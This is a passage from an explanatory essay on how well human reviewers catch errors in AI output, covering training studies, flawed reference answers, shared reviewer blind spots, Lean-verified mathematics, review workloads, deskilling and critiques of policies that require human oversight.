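A longer lesson with practice changed how French students worked with AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 students, mostly aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop where they tried prompts, evaluated the answers and revised the prompts where necessary. Two days later, all the students solved six science problems with a language model, using a suggested prompt for each as a starting point. Three of the suggested prompts left out important information.

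Students who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for students who did not. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other students. Their judgements of whether the AI's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, which suggests that they evaluated the answers better. Their final scores averaged 11.4 out of 20, about one point higher than the other students' average.

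Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ for the choice of prompts, using how often students accepted complete prompts as the catch rate and how often they accepted incomplete ones as the false-alarm rate. d′ was 0.53 for students from the workshop and 0.28 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The school had assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop probably changed the students' habits, at least for two days, but it is less clear that they became better at recognising a bad prompt.

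### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

A trial in medicine found that people can still be misled by wrong advice even after much longer training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the randomised trial, which involved physicians in Pakistan. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases.

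*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

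These averages probably understate the harm from each piece of wrong advice. If they cover all six cases, and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those three was about twice the average. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some may never have seen the errors.

The trial does not show that the training failed, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, or 14, or fewer. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups the same mixture of sound and faulty advice.

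### Courses built around checking

Engelhardt has reorganised his teaching of computational physics around checking simulations. Students must understand a simple version of a method before they may delegate it to AI. They write an Euler program of about 15 lines, watch it fail when the time step is too large, and reproduce it in a quiz without AI. They start using library routines and directing AI agents only later. They also predict the size, sign and units of each result before running anything, so they can compare the result with their prediction.

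He also gives students simulations with a fault, such as a wrong sign in the force or a time step ten times too large, and grades their diagnosis. His quizzes have used this format for years, but he now considers real sessions with AI agents the richest source of errors. In an oral exam, students explain AI-assisted code after software has removed its comments, so they cannot read them aloud.

This comes closest to the programme above, but Engelhardt reports no controlled data on whether his students catch more errors. He acknowledges that nobody knows how much practice without AI is enough. The diagnosis exercises could provide evidence fairly easily if some of the simulations were correct. Every simulation now contains a fault, so a student who knows this never has to decide whether to accept one.

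Tsutsui, Huang and colleagues, in *Toward a Verification and Validation Framework for Strategic AI Integration*, propose a three-step procedure for engineering courses at Purdue University. Students first learn to treat the AI as a knowledgeable but fallible colleague and question it from several angles. They then work out which parts of its answer they can trust. Finally, they compare the answer with the requirements, established knowledge, and results from other parts of the system. For the beam, that includes checking that the force at each support matches the load in the calculation for the column below.

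Comparing related calculations is a good check, but questioning the AI from several angles is weaker, because the AI may assume fixed ends every time. The evidence for the framework is instructors' reflections on three uses of AI. In one, an instructor used AI to check his own exam questions, and in another, students could write an optional report about AI in design. The paper has no systematic data from students, so it cannot show whether the framework helps them find errors.

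*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a 13-week course at Lehigh University in which students check more of the output from kinds of tools that fail more often. Gogovi puts the rate of invented bibliographic details at 30% to 50% when a general language model supplies references from memory, so students check every reference. Errors are much rarer when a tool extracts facts from a paper it can access, so students usually check a 25% sample.

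In surveys before and after the course, students' confidence that they could detect AI errors rose greatly. The effect size of 1.45 is a different statistic from d′ and measures how far these self-ratings rose relative to their spread. The French students' ratings of their own knowledge and habits were almost unrelated to their scores, so confidence is a poor substitute for a test with planted errors.

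It is sensible for students to check more carefully when the risk is higher, but they should also know how easily a sample can miss errors. Suppose a tool extracts 40 facts and gets two wrong. The probability that a random sample of ten contains neither error is (30 × 29)/(40 × 39), or about 56%. If a single wrong fact could change the conclusion, the student has to check all 40.

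## What human review cannot establish

Good review forms and training can raise the share of errors that reviewers catch. They don't help if the answer key is wrong, if every available reviewer has the same gap in their knowledge, or if there is more output than anyone has time to read.

### When the reference answer is wrong

The accuracy of a catch rate depends on the accuracy of the reference answers. If the AI output and the reference answer contain the same mistake, the scoring counts a reviewer's approval as correct and a reviewer's objection to the mistake as a false alarm.

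In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. The researchers scored the students' decisions against the labels in a public database, then against the verdicts of one radiologist and two trainees, who had graded the images without seeing those labels. This panel found 23 of the images too uncertain to classify.

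Over-reliance here means that a student agreed with the AI when the AI was wrong. On the other 27 images, it fell from 11.4% of decisions under the database labels to 7.8% under the panel's, although no student had changed a decision. The panel had reversed the answer for only five images. On three of them, the AI had contradicted the database and now turned out to be right, so 101 agreements with it no longer counted as over-reliance. On the other two, the AI had matched the database and was now wrong, so 51 agreements began to count. With 1,377 decisions in total, of which 157 originally counted as over-reliance:

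(157 − 101 + 51) / 1,377 = 107 / 1,377 ≈ 7.8%

This doesn't prove that the panel was right. Before discussing the images, its members agreed only slightly better than chance on the full five-grade scale (a kappa of 0.18). Baltay and colleagues call the panel's verdicts a competing reference, not a demonstrated improvement. The participants were also teenagers, not clinicians. But the measured over-reliance fell by almost a third because of five labels.

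The AI's apparent benefit also depended on which labels were used. The students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI help when their answers were scored against the database's labels. When the researchers used the panel's verdicts instead and counted all the uncertain images as healthy, or all of them as diseased, the gain was no longer statistically significant. The AI had learned from the same database, and it had helped mostly by steering students towards the database's label in doubtful cases. An AI marker trained on an exam board's old marks could likewise make teachers better at reproducing the board's habits without making their marking fairer.

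Engineers can sometimes settle a dispute between reviewers with a physical test, such as loading a bracket until it bends. An exam board has no such test for essays, but it can put scripts its blind markers cannot agree on in a separate category and publish the share of errors its reviewers catch with and without those scripts. Where competent examiners still disagree, a review can show that a mark is defensible but not that it is the only correct one.

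### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to if both have the same blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of the errors. The share that both miss is:

Both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

Here *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if knowing what one reviewer missed says nothing about the other, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. The term *m*² is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared blind spots. With the EduPanel catch rate of 44%, *m* is 0.56:

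| Correlation between misses | Errors both miss | Errors at least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |

A correlation of 0.5 between the errors two reviewers miss halves the benefit of the second reviewer, from 25 percentage points to about 12. Some errors may get past every reviewer. All 12 EduPanel experts accepted the same wrong account of cell division, so a panel of 12 would have done no better than any one of them. IStructE's rule that designer and checker should use different language models addresses the same problem of shared errors between models.

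A firm can estimate *r*, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, by having both separately check work with the same 100 planted errors. If each misses 56 errors, and 44 of those are the same, *r* is (0.44 − 0.3136)/0.2464, or about 0.5.

The firm can lower the correlation by giving the two reviewers different jobs. Suppose half of the errors are wrong assumptions and half are wrong arithmetic. One engineer concentrates on assumptions and catches 80% of those errors but only 8% of the arithmetic ones. The other concentrates on arithmetic, with the reverse results. Each catches 44% of all errors, but together they catch about 82%, because each catches most of the errors the other misses. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a second reviewer with different training may help more than a slightly better one with the same training.

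When either of two reviewers can send an output back, more correct outputs are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs and these mistakes are unrelated, up to about 19% of correct outputs will be sent back. A second reviewer also does not help catch errors that neither reviewer knows to look for.

### Outputs beyond the reviewer's competence

Reviewers who cannot follow an output can only judge whether it looks right. OpenAI faced this problem in February 2026, when it published an AI model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) says that correctness in such work is "hard to establish without expert review", and for some problems there are very few experts.

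One way round this is to ask for the output in a form that is easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Mathematicians can do something similar by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language. Lean's kernel, a small program, then checks whether every step follows from basic axioms.

Mathematicians needed tools for checking proofs by computer before AI wrote proofs. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres, which combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. Referees spent years on it and could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

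In 2026, AI companies published mathematics both with and without machine-checked proofs. In August, OpenAI released ten results and had its model write a Lean proof for each, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many but not all of the proofs had Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had them.

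OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. A complete Lean proof of the same argument could not have contained this error, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the incorrect step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It is unclear who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts.

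Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the majority that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which is reasonable because nobody can judge a model's record from its successes alone.

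Nobody can read the year's largest machine-checked result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with the help of the company's Claude model. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional proof. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean said it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

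### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person still has to check that the statement means what it should. A correct proof that a beam with fixed ends has an end moment of *wL*²/12 would not apply to a beam whose ends can rotate. Checking the statement is much less work than reading the proof, because a problem that takes millions of lines to prove may take only a few to state.

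The checker may also have faults. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Like the numerical libraries that Engelhardt trusts, the kernel is a single program that many people have tested.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that people have verified in Lean but considers this "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he does not know that such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. A reliabilist would answer that a checker with a good enough record can justify belief in a result even if the believer doesn't understand it. That seems right for an engineer who only needs the result to be true, but Friedman's standard is better for someone who has to teach the result,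 extend it, or notice when it doesn't apply.

A proof check doesn't assess originality either. All ten of the August results had Lean proofs, but Scientific American reports that experts complained that two of them used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Machine checking can also take a lot of work. The research organisation Epoch AI describes an 18-page AI proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that had not yet been formalised.

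Engineers can use less complete checks of the same kind, such as testing whether the forces on a beam balance. Teachers have no comparable check for whether a history essay supports its argument. A signature from an unqualified reviewer adds no evidence that an output is correct. If an output has no form that is easier to check, and nobody in the organisation could have produced or refuted it, the organisation should either find someone who can or not use the output.

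### More output than review hours

Suppose five reviewers each have 30 hours a week for reviewing, and a proper check takes half an hour. Together they can check 300 outputs a week. If the AI produces 400, the backlog grows by 100 a week, and after ten weeks the whole team would need more than three weeks to clear it.

If managers do not allow a backlog, the team can spread its 150 hours over all 400 outputs, which gives each about 22 minutes. If production doubles to 800, each output gets about 11 minutes, even if nobody decides to lower the standard. The team can also leave some outputs unreviewed, as happened at the company with 802 developers, where human review became less common as the number of changes per developer doubled.

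The October mathematics release shows how much faster a model can produce results than people can review them. If a referee needed 20 hours per manuscript, the 722 manuscripts would take 14,440 hours, or about nine years of full-time work for one person. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and computers can work on many results at once.

Experts' time is scarcer than these totals suggest, because few experts can judge any given manuscript. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 of the manuscripts connected with his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant, and only one of the manuscripts had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, found even the list of abstracts, which was about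 40 pages long, overwhelming.

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) consider the release a kind of pollution. In their view, mathematicians accept a theorem after reading, criticising and reusing it, and people have limited attention for this work. They argue that if unexamined manuscripts flood the literature, readers are certain to fall behind in separating good results from bad ones. They and Alan Perlis made a similar argument about software in 1979.

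"Guarantees" is too strong, because readers don't have to treat every manuscript equally. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have directed attention to results less likely to contain errors. But DeMillo and Lipton are right that publishing a result is different from getting a community to examine it.

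An engineering firm or exam board can limit production, an option mathematicians did not have in October. The team of five could cap the outputs it accepts at 300 a week, giving up some of the speed it hoped to gain from AI. If it checked a random sample instead, people would rely on outputs that nobody had checked.

### Using AI to help the reviewer

An AI reviewer can read faster than a person and may know subjects that the person does not, so it could help when human reviewers lack time or competence. In a promising case described in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in a paper he co-wrote in 2023, in a section he had long had doubts about.

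Such a flag saves a lot of time because it tells the expert where to look. But one person's experience with five flags is little evidence of how often AI raises false alarms, and it cannot show how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. Castillo-Ramirez could also judge whether each flag identified a real mistake. A reviewer who could not follow the mathematics would have had to trust the AI's flags.

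The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that AI help can bring non-expert reviewers up to the AI's level of accuracy but gives them little extra protection against its mistakes. On the questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two best answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. Most of the gain came from questions that the AI got right.

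The formula for shared misses also works for a person and an AI reviewer if it allows for different miss rates:

Both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

Suppose the person misses 56% of errors and the AI reviewer misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, they catch 83% together. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they catch 72%, barely more than the 70% the AI reviewer catches alone. These figures assume that the person reviews the work before seeing the AI reviewer's report, because someone who has just read "no problems found" may check less carefully.

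An AI reviewer's miss rate may be higher for AI-written work. Xu and colleagues warn that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor. A firm therefore has to measure the miss rate on real errors from the tool it uses, rather than rely on the reviewing model's scores on other tasks.

If two models disagree, someone still has to decide between them. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, used GPT-5.6 Sol to check one of the headline results from the October release. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, the model's output described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This does not establish that the result was wrong, because the checking model may have been mistaken. Settling the question still required an expert, and expert time was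 already scarce.

Students who use AI to check AI-written code have the same difficulty and less knowledge to resolve it. In a study by Cassee and colleagues, some software students asked the AI to explain the code it had produced. This can help them understand the code, but if the AI misunderstood the task, its explanation may repeat the misunderstanding. Others had the AI work in small steps that they could test, which is a stronger check because running the code can show that the AI's claims about it are wrong.

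AI help is therefore most useful for deciding where people should spend their time. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 80 of the week's 800 outputs. Checking these takes the team 40 hours, which leaves 110 hours for a random sample of 220 unflagged outputs. The firm can use the sample to estimate how much the AI reviewer misses and tell whether the arrangement still works. But the other 500 outputs go out without a human check, so the firm should not describe them as reviewed by a person.

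### Losing the skill to check

The more an organisation relies on AI to do the work and help check it, the less practice its people get. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among operators in highly automated settings such as chemical plants and aircraft.

Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only watches may gradually lose them. Taking over when something has gone wrong also calls for more skill than normal running. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on what they learned by running it manually, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to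 step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Her argument fits engineering review well. An engineer who has sized hundreds of beams by hand will probably sense that 53.3 kNm is too low for the 8 m beam. A graduate who has only approved AI calculations may not sense this, and the firm may not notice the difference until the experienced engineers retire.

Recent evidence is consistent with the argument, but no single study tests all of it. The closest to a direct test of lost skill is a medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI arrived to 22.4%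 afterwards. The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the fall.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 programmers who had to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that reviewers need. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect, but the quiz followed a single short session and measured how much people had learned, so it cannot show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

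Cassee and colleagues followed their students for much longer, a whole semester, but had no group without AI. They found that the students' own descriptions revealed which of them had given up their judgement to the AI, but standard survey questions did not. They also describe an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which ten advanced students changed an unfamiliar program. With AI, students who only partly understood the program could complete a task that similar students without AI could not. Finished work is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it could have checked it.

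Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A firm could have each engineer do one calculation in 20 without AI and compare it with the AI's version. The firm could also track the results of planted-error tests over the years. If a calculation takes three hours by hand, this practice adds an average of nine minutes per calculation. Nobody knows whether one in 20 is enough to maintain skill. The firm can expect pressure to drop the practice, because stopping saves time immediately and any loss of skill appears much later.

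### Does requiring a human reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. A public body can then adopt a faulty or controversial system and defend it by saying that a person oversees it.

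Human review can also shift blame onto the reviewer. If an AI marking system fails a student unfairly and a teacher has clicked "approve", the school and the supplier can both say that the teacher made the decision. But the teacher may have had two minutes per script and no say in buying the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

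Green wants public bodies to justify using an algorithm at all before they rely on human oversight to make it safe. They would also have to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public scrutiny. His argument concerns government, but the evidence from marking supports its main premise, since reviewers in several experiments missed a large share of the errors.

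An engineer who seals a design is a named person whom clients, courts and licensing boards can hold to account. Without that person, it could be unclear whether the designer, the software company or the developer of the underlying model is responsible. The engineer also has a reason to refuse work they cannot verify, because they could lose their licence.

Naming someone as responsible preserves accountability only if that person had the time, knowledge and authority to reach a different decision. Otherwise, it transfers blame, as Green describes. An engineer in responsible charge has directed the work from the beginning and can refuse to seal it, but a teacher who has to clear a queue of AI-generated marks by Friday may have no such control.

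Measured catch rates make it harder for an organisation to shift blame in this way. An exam board whose tests show that its reviewers catch 44% of wrong marks can expect them to miss about 28 of every 50, even if they all work as well as they did in the tests. A reviewer may be answerable for carelessness with a particular script, but the board accepted that rate of error when it approved the arrangement.
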